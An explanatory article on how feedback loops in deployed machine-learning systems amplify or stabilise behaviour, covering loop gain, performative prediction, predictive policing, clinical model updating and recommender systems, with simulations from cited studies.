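# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems: how they amplify or stabilise behaviour, and how to detect them

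## What is a feedback loop in an AI system, and what makes it amplify or stabilise?

An AI system has a feedback loop when its output changes its own later input. For example, a credit-scoring model helps a lender decide who gets a loan, and the lender then fits the next model to data that includes whether those borrowers repaid. Similarly, a chatbot's answer becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next one. In both cases, input that looks like information about the world is partly a result of the system's earlier output.

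The idea of feedback comes from engineering. In their control textbook, Åström and Murray (2006) use the term for two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. They call this a closed loop, and breaking the connection makes it an open loop. Control engineers build closed loops on purpose. For example, a steam engine's governor closes the throttle as the engine speeds up, which keeps the speed roughly constant. In AI systems the loop is often a by-product, as when a ranking changes what people do and records of their behaviour become inputs to the ranking. Åström and Murray also warn that everyday reasoning about cause and effect becomes circular when each part influences the other, so it helps to follow one case step by step and then put numbers on it.

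### One loop, round by round

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a search engine whose classifier predicts whether a result is "newsy", meaning relevant to people who want to read the news. The paper calls the example a caricature, but each of its steps is ordinary. The classifier has learned from historical data that newsy pages tend to have a high click-through rate, the share of people shown a result who click on it.

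Suppose in the first round a page scores slightly too high, perhaps because a famous name in its title drew some extra clicks. The engine features the page, and people click on it more because it is prominent. In the second round, the classifier's input includes the higher click-through rate, so the score goes up and the engine features the page for more queries. The page then gets more clicks, and its score rises again in the third round.

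The classifier's weights stay the same in every round, and the loop runs entirely through the page's click record. Retraining, or fitting the model again on newer data, can add another loop, but this one works without it.

A strong correlation between a model's successive scores is not evidence of a feedback loop. A page about an election, for example, will score high on both Monday and Tuesday simply because there is an election. Wager and colleagues therefore define feedback as the difference between tomorrow's prediction and the prediction the model would have made tomorrow had it never published any. Nobody can observe that counterfactual prediction directly, so they propose adding a little random noise to the published predictions and checking whether it affects later ones.

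The strength of the loop is its gain, g, which is the change in the next round's output caused by a one-unit change in this round's output. Suppose one extra point of newsiness score makes the page prominent enough to raise its click-through rate by 2 percentage points, and the classifier adds a quarter of a point to the score for each percentage point. One extra point of score then adds half a point in the next round, so g = 0.5. Wager and colleagues derive the gain the same way in the linear case, by multiplying the effect of the published prediction on the model's inputs by the weight the model puts on those inputs. A design team could therefore double the gain by making the featured box twice as effective at drawing clicks, without changing the classifier and perhaps without knowing that it exists.

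### The arithmetic of gain

The simplest model of a loop is

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + d

where x(t) is the distance of the output in round t from where it would otherwise have stood, and d is a push from outside. The push may come once, like an odd burst of clicks on one day, or it may last, like an election season that lifts clicks on the page in every round.

With a constant push of d = 1 each round and a starting output of zero, a loop with g = 0.5 produces 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and settles at 2. With g = 0.9 it produces 1, 1.9, 2.71 and settles at 10. The value where the output settles is an equilibrium, a state that the loop reproduces from one round to the next. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives its value as d/(1 − g). The stronger loop also takes longer to settle. The output covers nine-tenths of the distance to equilibrium in four rounds at g = 0.5, but needs 22 rounds at g = 0.9. An observer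 who stops after five rounds at g = 0.9 sees a displacement of about 4 out of an eventual 10.

Small differences in gain have a large effect on the final displacement when the gain is close to 1. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final displacement from 10 to 20, so an estimate of 0.9 ± 0.05 is compatible with a final displacement of about 7 to 20.

When the gain g is above 1, the output no longer settles. At g = 1.1, a single push of 1 grows to about 6.7 after 20 rounds and about 117 after 50. The equilibrium formula still gives a value (−10 for a lasting push of 1), and a system placed exactly there would stay there, but any departure from it grows by a tenth each round. An equilibrium is stable only if small departures die out, which in this model requires a gain between −1 and 1.

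| Loop gain | A single push of 1, over the next four rounds | A lasting push of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | settles at 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.1, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46 | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.13, 0.06 | settles at 0.67 |
| −1.2 | −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07 | swings more and more widely |

A loop with a gain above 0 is an amplifying loop, because the returning change pushes in the same direction as the original one. If the gain is above 1, it is a runaway loop. Many amplifying loops never run away. They make a disturbance larger than it would otherwise have been, then hold it at that size.

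A gain g below 0 makes a stabilising loop, in which the returning change opposes the original one. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) discusses an agency with too few inspectors for all its sites. Incidents fall at a site in proportion to the inspection it gets and rise where nobody inspects. If the agency sends its inspectors wherever it predicts the most incidents, they reduce incidents there, and the next prediction is lower. At g = −0.5, a single disturbance of 1 comes back as −0.5, then 0.25, and soon disappears. If the agency overreacts, at g = −1.2, each change comes back reversed and larger, so the swings grow.

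### Direction, stability and merit

People often conflate three questions about feedback: whether it reinforces or counteracts the original change, whether the loop as a whole settles down, and whether the state it settles into is desirable.

The terms "positive" and "negative" feedback can be confusing. In systems theory, positive feedback reinforces a change and negative feedback counteracts it. Elsewhere, as Pagan and colleagues point out, the words often mean good and bad. They cite a survey that describes a "negative feedback loop" in which people who have been in prison have less access to finance and so reoffend more, although this loop is positive in the systems theory sense.

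They also warn that a loop's direction does not determine whether it is stable. A positive loop can be stable if something in it saturates. The search engine has a limited number of prominent places, and a click-through rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a page whose score at first grows by a tenth each round will slow down and stop somewhere near the ceiling. The gain therefore varies with the score, from above 1 at low scores to below 1 at high ones. A loop of this shape can have more than one resting point. The direction may also change with conditions, since the same system can reinforce slow variations in its input and counteract fast ones, or the reverse.

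Negative feedback can be unstable even in a linear system if the reaction is too strong, as at g = −1.2, or delayed. For example, a correction might remove 80 per cent of any deviation each round. If it acts at once, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.04. If it responds to the deviation from two rounds earlier, it keeps pushing after the error has gone, and the deviation reaches −1.56 by the sixth round and 2.15 by the tenth. According to Åström and Murray, a good thermostat switches the heater off before the room reaches the set temperature, because the heater and sensor both lag.

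Pagan and colleagues write that positive feedback is guaranteed to produce instability in linear systems. This is true when feedback sets the rate at which a level changes (rate of change = k·x), but not in the model above, which is linear and settles at 2 with a positive gain of 0.5. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on system dynamics use "positive feedback" in the first sense, for a system whose rate of advance depends directly on its current level and which is expected to grow exponentially. In that convention, the level stays constant when k is zero, so any k above zero makes it grow.

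In the round-by-round model, a disturbance carries over only through the loop, so when g is zero it is gone in the next round. Subtracting x(t) from both sides of the equation gives the change per round, (g − 1)·x(t) + d, so k in the rate convention corresponds to g − 1. A gain of 0.5 is therefore a k of −0.5, and the level decays unless something renews it. Feedback is positive in the rate sense only above a gain of 1, the point where runaway begins in the round-by-round model.

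This matters when someone chooses a model's inputs. If the newsiness classifier uses last week's click-through rate, a page's undeserved lead fades each week, and moderate feedback can only slow that. If it uses the page's lifetime total of clicks, the lead never fades, and the same moderate feedback adds to it every round.

A feedback loop can be stable and still produce bad results, as a simulation by Pagan and colleagues shows. They modelled 1,000 users in two groups and a recommender that predicts each user's interest in one item from past clicks, recommends the item if the prediction passes 0.5, and refits its model after each round. In one run, the two groups were equally interested on average, but the system's records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks corrected the records, and the error had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. In another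 run, recommending the item made a click 20 per cent more likely, and not recommending it made a click 20 per cent less likely. The model came to predict these inflated and deflated clicks instead of real interest. After about 10,000 steps, its error settled at roughly +0.2 for the more interested group and −0.2 for the other.

Both loops were stable, but one removed a bias and the other created one. The researchers chose the simulations' assumptions to isolate each effect, so the numbers don't show how large either effect would be on a real platform.

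### Where the output re-enters

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part of the decision process the output changes. The process starts with a person's real characteristics, which are recorded imperfectly as the features the model uses. The model makes a prediction, a decision and an outcome follow, and the case may be added to the training data. The decision can affect almost any of these stages.

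- A *sampling loop* changes who turns up. Speech assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers; if those speakers give up on the product, its new training data comes from native speakers only, and the product can get worse still for everyone else. In the simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers resembled the remaining mix. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 in 10,000 steps.
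- An *individual loop* changes the people themselves, as when a news recommender shifts its readers' opinions.
- A *feature loop* changes what the records show about a person, whether or not the person has changed. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, which only someone whose application the lender approved can do.
- An *outcome loop* changes the event that the model is trying to predict. A lender charges a risky applicant more interest, and the higher interest makes default more likely.
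- An *ML model loop* (ML for machine learning) changes which cases enter the training data. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them.

An outcome loop closes only if somebody feeds the outcome of a decision back into the system, for instance by retraining on it. Retraining creates a loop only if the model's decisions affect the data, either by determining which cases enter it or by changing the cases themselves. Otherwise, retraining only updates the model to reflect changes in the world, however often its developers do it.

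The remedy also depends on the type of loop. Sampling and ML model loops distort which people the data represents, and feature and outcome loops can distort the measurements. An individual loop can produce accurate data about people whom earlier decisions have made unequal, and better measurement does not correct that inequality.

Some feedback loops arise when people deliberately respond to a system's decisions or rules. Pagan and colleagues call these loops adversarial, without implying malice. For example, after a college publishes its admission rule, an applicant might study harder, which changes the person, or only practise the entrance test, which changes just a feature, the test score. Pagan and colleagues concede that these two kinds of change are hard to tell apart and that much of the literature blurs them.

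Lending can involve all five types of loop at once. In the linear model, the gains of loops with the same delay add together. Two loops with gains of 0.6 and 0.5 would each settle alone, but together they have a gain of 1.1 and run away. A team that tests each loop with the other switched off will find both stable and miss the combined effect.

The classification is based on 27 papers, many of them about fairness in decisions about people, and it covers every example in them. It also applies loosely to language models. A chatbot that reads its own earlier answer is in something like a feature loop, because its output has changed its input but not its weights. A model trained on its predecessor's text is in an ML model loop.

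### Routes of return and their delays

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes several routes by which AI output feeds back into AI systems. People act on a model's output, and developers then train on records of what people did. Algorithms that predict house prices influence those prices, which are then used in the next predictions. Text from language models ends up in public datasets that developers use for training. Workers paid to label data by hand may also give the task to another AI model, whose output then becomes training data.

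Agents are language models that take a series of actions with tools and read the results. They add shorter feedback routes, one of which is the context, the text a model reads when it produces its next output. Another is external memory, the records an agent writes during one task and retrieves in later ones. The delays below are rough estimates, based mostly on how each route works.

| Route | What comes back | Typical delay |
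|---|---|---|
| Context | the model's own earlier text and the results of its actions | seconds to minutes |
| People's behaviour | clicks, purchases, applications, departures | minutes to months |
| External memory | notes from an agent's earlier tasks | until a later task retrieves them |
| The web | AI-written pages that a search step fetches | hours to weeks, while search engines index them |
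| Recorded outcomes | repayments, sale prices, arrests, deaths | days to years |
| Training data | any of the above, through a new fit of the model | hours for some recommenders, months or more for large language models |

A loop's route alone does not show whether it is self-reinforcing, although Kolt and colleagues present these loops mainly that way. An overestimate of a house's value might raise the asking price, or it might leave the house unsold until the seller cuts the price. Measuring the gain is the only way to tell which effect is larger.

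Gain is measured per round, so the time people have to react depends on the delay in each round. At g = 1.1, a disturbance doubles in about seven rounds. That could be a few minutes of conversation in a chatbot's context, or seven years for a model that its developer retrains once a year. Over seven years, users, competitors and the model's design will all have changed, and the slow growth will be hard to distinguish from the effects of those changes.

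*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes feedback loops as a maintenance cost. It observes that live systems that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour, which makes it hard to predict before release what a model will do. Loops that act gradually, as may happen when a team updates its models infrequently, are also harder to detect and fix. The paper distinguishes direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them, and a change to either alters the clicks that both depend on. The two systems can also belong to different companies. In the paper's other example, two investment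 firms each use a model to predict the stock market, and a bug in one firm's model changes how the other firm buys and sells.

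## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

A navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down the fastest road can make that road slow. Similarly, a lender that charges higher interest rates to borrowers it predicts may default can make them more likely to default. Both are cases of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics, particularly what happens when developers retrain in response to the change.

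### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Developers usually do not know this map and see only the data that followed the models they deployed.

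Retraining then becomes a loop in which the developer deploys a model, collects the data that follow, fits a new model to minimise average error on those data, and deploys it.

Suppose the organisers of a free festival publish an attendance forecast each year. On average, 10,000 people would come even if the forecast were zero, and every extra 1,000 in the forecast attracts another 500. Mean attendance, in thousands, is therefore 10 + 0.5 × the forecast. Each year the organisers forecast the attendance that the last forecast produced. If they start at 0, their forecasts run 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20. A forecast of 20 brings 20,000 people, so they have no reason to change it. This is the round-by-round model from the previous section, with a gain of 0.5 and a lasting push of 10.

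With 1.1 in place of 0.5, the forecasts are 0, 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 and never level off. Every forecast is too low, and the error grows each year. An organiser who saw only these errors could easily conclude that the festival was becoming more popular for reasons unrelated to the forecasts.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

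ε < γ/β

The three constants have the following meanings.

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The proof measures this with the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of probability into another.
- β, the *joint smoothness*, limits how much the slope of the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit.
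- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply around the best model, so a shift in the data cannot move the best model far.

A one-unit change in the deployed model moves the data by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the next model by at most εβ/γ. The size of the loop gain is therefore at most εβ/γ, and the condition keeps this bound below 1. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.5 for the festival, or 1.1 in the version that never settles. The condition limits the size of the response, whatever its direction, so it also covers self-defeating forecasts, such as a warning of crowds that keeps people at home.

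Some systems will settle even when ε exceeds γ/β, because the constants describe worst cases. But all the theorem's assumptions are necessary. For each one, Perdomo and colleagues constructed a problem that violates it and in which retraining never converges. They also give a simple example in which the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the prediction reaches a half, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

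Developers can also retrain on data from earlier rounds. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that methods that do this converge for a broader class of problems. Simply pooling all past years does not make the festival forecasts converge at 1.1, though. They run 0, 10, 15.5, 19.4, 22.3, growing more slowly but still without limit.

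### A stable model need not be a good one

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the other model's deployment would produce. At the festival, a forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal, provided the forecast does not affect how widely attendance varies around its mean.

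The stable and optimal models differ in an example that Perdomo and colleagues build from biased coins. To fill in some numbers, suppose the model predicts a 0.5 + θ chance of heads for one kind of coin, and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For a second kind, heads and tails are swapped. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so it predicts heads 75 per cent of the time for the first kind, which matches the true rate. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, but only 77 per cent land heads. Its mean squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated prediction makes the coins more biased and so easier to predict.

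"Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest prediction error. If heads stood for loan default, the optimal model would push risky borrowers further towards default than the stable model would.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex. *Outside the Echo Chamber*, a 2021 paper on minimising error under performativity, shows why the weak response matters. It describes a problem whose only stable model has the highest error of any model on the data it produces. This happens when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. Retraining is certain to converge in that range, so it leads to the worst available model.

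Finding the optimal model is harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that a developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once. To check whether it is optimal, the developer would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data that its own deployment would have produced.

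### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to recommend where officers should patrol. If officers record more crime where they patrol, the records come to reflect the software's earlier recommendations.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They also used a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but neighbourhoods in two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city. They ran the algorithm on the records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about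 the same in both groups.

That result involves no feedback, because the algorithm simply reproduced the bias in a fixed set of records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a simulation in which police found 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the extra crimes were added to the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted places and elsewhere then grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20 per cent figure, so the simulation shows how feedback can widen the gap, but not how strong the effect is in Oakland.

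Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such a loop can run away. They modelled one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B, using an urn of red and black balls to represent the crime record. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The neighbourhood the officer does not visit adds nothing to the record.

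If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, no one can learn this from the record. The split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

If a visit turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, the patrols eventually all go to B, as Ensign and colleagues proved. From an even split, B supplies 52.4 per cent of new records, which raises its share of patrols and then its share of later records. As long as both places are patrolled, B's share of new records is larger than its share of patrols, so no split between them can last.

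The proof concerns the long run, and convergence can be very slow. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and follows its average path, B receives 90 per cent of patrols only after about 35 billion recorded crimes. A wider gap in crime rates speeds this up, as does discarding old data sooner. A simulation of two Oakland neighbourhoods used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. After each round, every ball had a 1 per cent chance of being removed, to imitate software that discards old data. Allocating patrols in proportion to the crime rates would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to the first neighbourhood, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending all of them there.

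Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is present. If reports and discoveries count equally and both track true crime, the loop still distorts the patrols but no longer runs away. By the researchers' formula, the first Oakland neighbourhood would then receive about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 56.7. Ensign and colleagues rightly emphasise that reports do not remove the error, but in this case they make it small.

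One proposed correction is to discard some discovered crimes before they reach the software. If officers go to area A 90 per cent of the time and area B 10 per cent of the time, the force discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. The remaining records then reflect how much crime each area has, instead of how often officers patrol it. When crime rates are equal, this discards 82 per cent of all discoveries, so a force might prefer the equivalent method of giving each discovery less weight the more often officers visit the area.

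In a simulation with PredPol's algorithm, uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run and did not converge to the true ratio, while corrected predictions fluctuated around it. The correction works without access to the software's inner workings, but it assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search some people more readily than others, the records left after the correction will still be biased.

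Critics of the Oakland study objected to its focus on drugs. PredPol told Mic that it did not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crimes because independent survey data existed, and that the argument applied to any crime records with uneven coverage. Other critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, that most drug use happens indoors, and that the feedback result does not depend on where users live.

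The objection about homes does not defeat the feedback argument. PredPol's objection is stronger, because victims report most car thefts themselves, and in the urn model feedback is much weaker when most records come from such reports. Both simulations also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, they can lower the number of crimes recorded in an area and so reduce later predictions there, which would counteract the amplification. Neither study estimates which effect is larger.

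Evidence from real deployments is thin. The Markup (2021) noted that Lum and Isaac's study involved no actual PredPol predictions. It also described research in Los Angeles by the company's founders, who found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. But human analysts often work from the same police records as the software, as Lum and Isaac point out, so this comparison would not reveal a feedback loop common to both.

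### Clinical models that learn from their own mistakes

In medicine, a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts and then look correct in the training data. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the clinicians believe it, they may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the hospital's records, and the next version of the model learns from them.

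The researchers simulated this with records of 31,269 stays in a Boston hospital's intensive care units, where about 10 per cent of patients died. When the model flagged a patient who had survived, they changed the label to "died" with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model. They updated the model on the altered labels and tested it on separate patients whose labels they had not changed.

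With full trust, the false positive rate of a logistic regression model (the share of survivors it flags) started at 20 per cent and kept rising over about 50 updates, while its AUC (area under the curve) stayed flat. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four survivors score 10, 20, 30 and 40, two patients who died score 60 and 80, and the model flags anyone above 50. If an update adds 25 points to every score, the order and the perfect AUC don't change, but the model now flags two of the four survivors.

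Sometimes the problem shows up in AUC. In the same study, AUC dropped when the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the updated model ended up worse than one that had not been updated since 1997.

The researchers reset the decision threshold after every update to bring the false positive rate back to 20 per cent. This did not stop the rise, because they set the threshold using the accumulated records, which listed many earlier false alarms as deaths.

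How fast false positives rose depended heavily on which data each update used. They rose fastest with a single small adjustment on only the newest batch, the form of online updating that needs the least computation. Refitting on all data, including the records from before deployment, produced one of the slowest rises, because those older labels were correct and diluted the altered ones. The benefit came mostly from the old data rather than the refitting. A single adjustment on all the data did about as well as a full refit, while a full refit on the past year alone did badly. Earlier research without a feedback loop had recommended refitting on the past year because this adapts fastest when hospital practice changes. A hospital therefore needs to know whether it has a loop before choosing an update schedule.

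Scepticism helped too. The false positive rate rose more slowly when simulated clinicians followed the model only part of the time.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and a quick calculation shows how extreme it is. Out of 100 patients, 10 die and the model wrongly flags 18 of the 90 survivors. With full trust in the model, recorded mortality would rise from 10 to 28 per cent in the first batch, and a real hospital would surely notice. The mechanism is more worrying when trust and error rates are low, because the change in mortality might be mistaken for a change in the patients.

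A live hospital would also lack the clean test labels that exposed the problem in the simulation. A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), warns that a deteriorating model can seem stable or even improving when the hospital scores it against the labels it observes. Before deploying a model, hospitals often run a "silent trial" in which clinicians do not see the predictions. Such a trial cannot reveal this loop, because the loop only occurs when clinicians see the predictions.

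The follow-up, which again used a simulation, also found that tuning a model to perform best at launch can make it perform worse later. The threshold with the best initial score on a common accuracy measure had a false positive rate of 19 per cent, but a stricter threshold, with a rate of 9 per cent, performed better on average from about the fourth year of updates. For a real case, the researchers cite a 2020 analysis in which Malik found that price estimates from Zillow, the American property website, amplified errors in house prices, particularly when the estimates were too high.

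### Accurate predictions that do harm

The intensive care loop starts with a wrong prediction, but a correct prediction can also start a harmful loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works, describes a cancer treatment example from van Amsterdam and colleagues. In this example, a survival model leads doctors to favour patients with slow-growing tumours for aggressive treatment, and patients with fast-growing tumours then do worse.

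A hypothetical example shows how acting on an accurate prediction can cause harm that nobody notices. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 60 survive with treatment and 30 without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. A model is trained while everyone receives treatment, and it correctly predicts survival rates of 60 and 70 per cent. Doctors then treat only the group with the better prognosis. Thirty more patients with fast-growing tumours die, and the treatment doesn't improve survival in the other group.

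The model's AUC for survival, the usual measure of how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.55 before deployment to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. After one refit, the model predicts 30 and 70 per cent for the two groups. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, and further refits don't change them, so the model is performatively stable.

Accuracy after deployment is therefore poor evidence that a clinical model helps. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York made a similar point when the Science Media Centre asked experts about a study of this problem. He said that judging a technology only by its accuracy ignores who it is for and the situations it is meant for. According to Fybish and Susnjak, van Amsterdam and colleagues want developers to design and validate models for their effect on patients' outcomes. That may require expensive controlled trials or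 strong assumptions about cause and effect.

Fybish and Susnjak also cite medical evidence that self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions have affected patients' survival, although they do not tie it to a particular predictive model. Other clinical predictions can prevent the outcome they predict. A warning that a patient will be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the prediction looks wrong even though the warning succeeded.

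### How far the theory's assumptions hold

The convergence theorem assumes that the data depend only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. This rules out intrinsic drift, meaning changes that would have happened without the model. A festival that is also growing in popularity breaks this assumption, and separating that growth from the changes caused by the model requires a test designed for the purpose.

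The theorem also assumes that people finish reacting before the next round of training. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's model treats them. If festival attendance moves only halfway to its new level each year, the forecasts still approach 20, but the gap shrinks by a quarter each year instead of a half. An organiser who measured the effect of a forecast after one year would find 0.25, half the true effect. Researchers have extended the convergence proofs to gradual reactions, under further conditions on how the data change between rounds.

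In the original theory, the data depend on the model's exact parameters. But most people see only the model's output, such as a loan decision or a recommended route, and two models with different parameters may give everyone the same output. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data depend on the model's predictions. In the paper's version, the loss must be convex in the predictions instead of the parameters, a condition that neural networks can meet much more easily.

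Several organisations may also deploy models on the same population. A bank's applicants respond to other banks' rules as well as its own, so its competitors also change the data it retrains on. Some of the models in the survey settle under these conditions, and others become chaotic.

The largest gap is in the evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that built a real-world dataset of a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data that followed each. Doing so would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers usually take a real, static dataset instead and invent a rule for how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit records. Their simulated applicants change features such as the number of open credit lines to look safer, and the researchers chose how difficult those changes were. Experiments like this can confirm that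 the mathematics works as stated, but they don't measure the sensitivity ε in real populations, because the researchers' assumptions determine it.

Studying these effects with real data is most promising when a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the features the model uses. Some American school districts predict which students may not graduate and give them extra help. A student's past grades stay the same, so researchers need to learn only how the prediction affects graduation. But records from a single model are often not enough. If the model gave all students with the same grades the same prediction, researchers cannot compare them with similar students who received a different one.

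## Do recommender systems amplify what people already choose?

A recommender system picks items, such as videos, songs or products, from a large catalogue to show each person. It learns what to show from people's past choices. Since its recommendations influenced those choices, it may be learning partly from its own output.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a five-step feedback loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users.

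- *Ranking.* The system narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. It then scores each one for the user by combining predictions, such as how long they will watch and whether they will share it.
- *Exposure.* The 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores go to the user's phone. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day.
- *Choice.* The user watches about 120 of these for five seconds or more and swipes past the rest.
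- *Logging.* The platform records what the user did with each video.
- *Retraining.* The system updates its model from those records, including the user's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents their tastes. The updated model produces the next ranking.

If a video is never shown to a user, the log has no evidence of whether they would have watched it, just as an unvisited neighbourhood adds nothing to the record in the urn model of policing. If the system underestimates someone's interest in chess, it shows them few chess videos and collects little data that could correct the estimate.

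### Three kinds of amplification

People who say that recommender systems amplify choices may mean that popular items gain a larger share of everyone's choices, that one person's choices narrow, or that a person's tastes change, so that they would choose differently even if the recommendations stopped.

Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose ten people each listen only to their own favourite artist, and then all follow a recommendation to spend half their listening time on the same star. Each person now listens to two artists instead of one, so each person's listening is more varied, but the star's share of all listening has risen from zero to half. If everyone would drop the star as soon as the recommendations stopped, their tastes have not changed.

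A platform can see the first two effects in its logs, but a change in taste is much harder to see because the logs only record what people chose while the system was influencing them.

### Degenerate loops

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) presents an early theory of how people's tastes could keep growing more extreme. It distinguishes a filter bubble, in which the system shows a person a limited range of items, from an echo chamber, in which repeated exposure to an item strengthens the person's interest in it or dislike of it.

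The model represents a user's interest in each item as a number that can change after every round of recommendations and clicks. The loop is degenerate if these numbers eventually move arbitrarily far from where they started. The degeneracy is weak if they may still return between ever larger swings, as a random walk does, and strong if they move away permanently.

In the simplest case, each round changes the interest by k times its current value. This loop degenerates when k is above 0 or below −2. Since k is g − 1, as in the rate convention, this is the usual condition that the gain g is above 1 or below −1. At k = 0.02, an interest or a dislike doubles in about 35 rounds. At k = −0.1, either one halves in about seven rounds.

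A recommender that always shows a person's current favourites sends those items through the loop again and again. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones to the pool. Both measures slow the degeneration by spreading exposure over more items.

The theory does not specify the value of k for real people. It could be positive because of growing familiarity or negative because of boredom, and it might well be positive for a political cause but negative for a pop song. Real behaviour also cannot grow without limit, since nobody can watch more than 24 hours of video a day.

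### The diversity paradox

Some studies of recommender systems have found a *diversity paradox*, in which each person's choices become more varied while the population's choices become more concentrated, as with the ten listeners. Other studies have found that individual choices narrow too. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues used a simulation to investigate this disagreement.

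The researchers started with real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two more years. At each choice, a simulated user had a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of taking an item from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, they chose for themselves from a mixture of popular items, items from their own history and unfamiliar items. The researchers tested eight recommendation algorithms at adoption rates from 0 to 100 per cent, retraining the algorithms after each simulated month.

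They measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person consumed all their items equally often and approaches 1 if one item out of many accounts for nearly all their consumption. A lower Gini therefore means more diverse consumption.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had lower Gini coefficients under all eight algorithms. On Amazon the differences were small, and some algorithms slightly raised the Gini at intermediate adoption rates. Taken alone, the final Last.fm figures suggest that recommendations diversify what individuals consume. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion from Amazon data four months earlier, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*.

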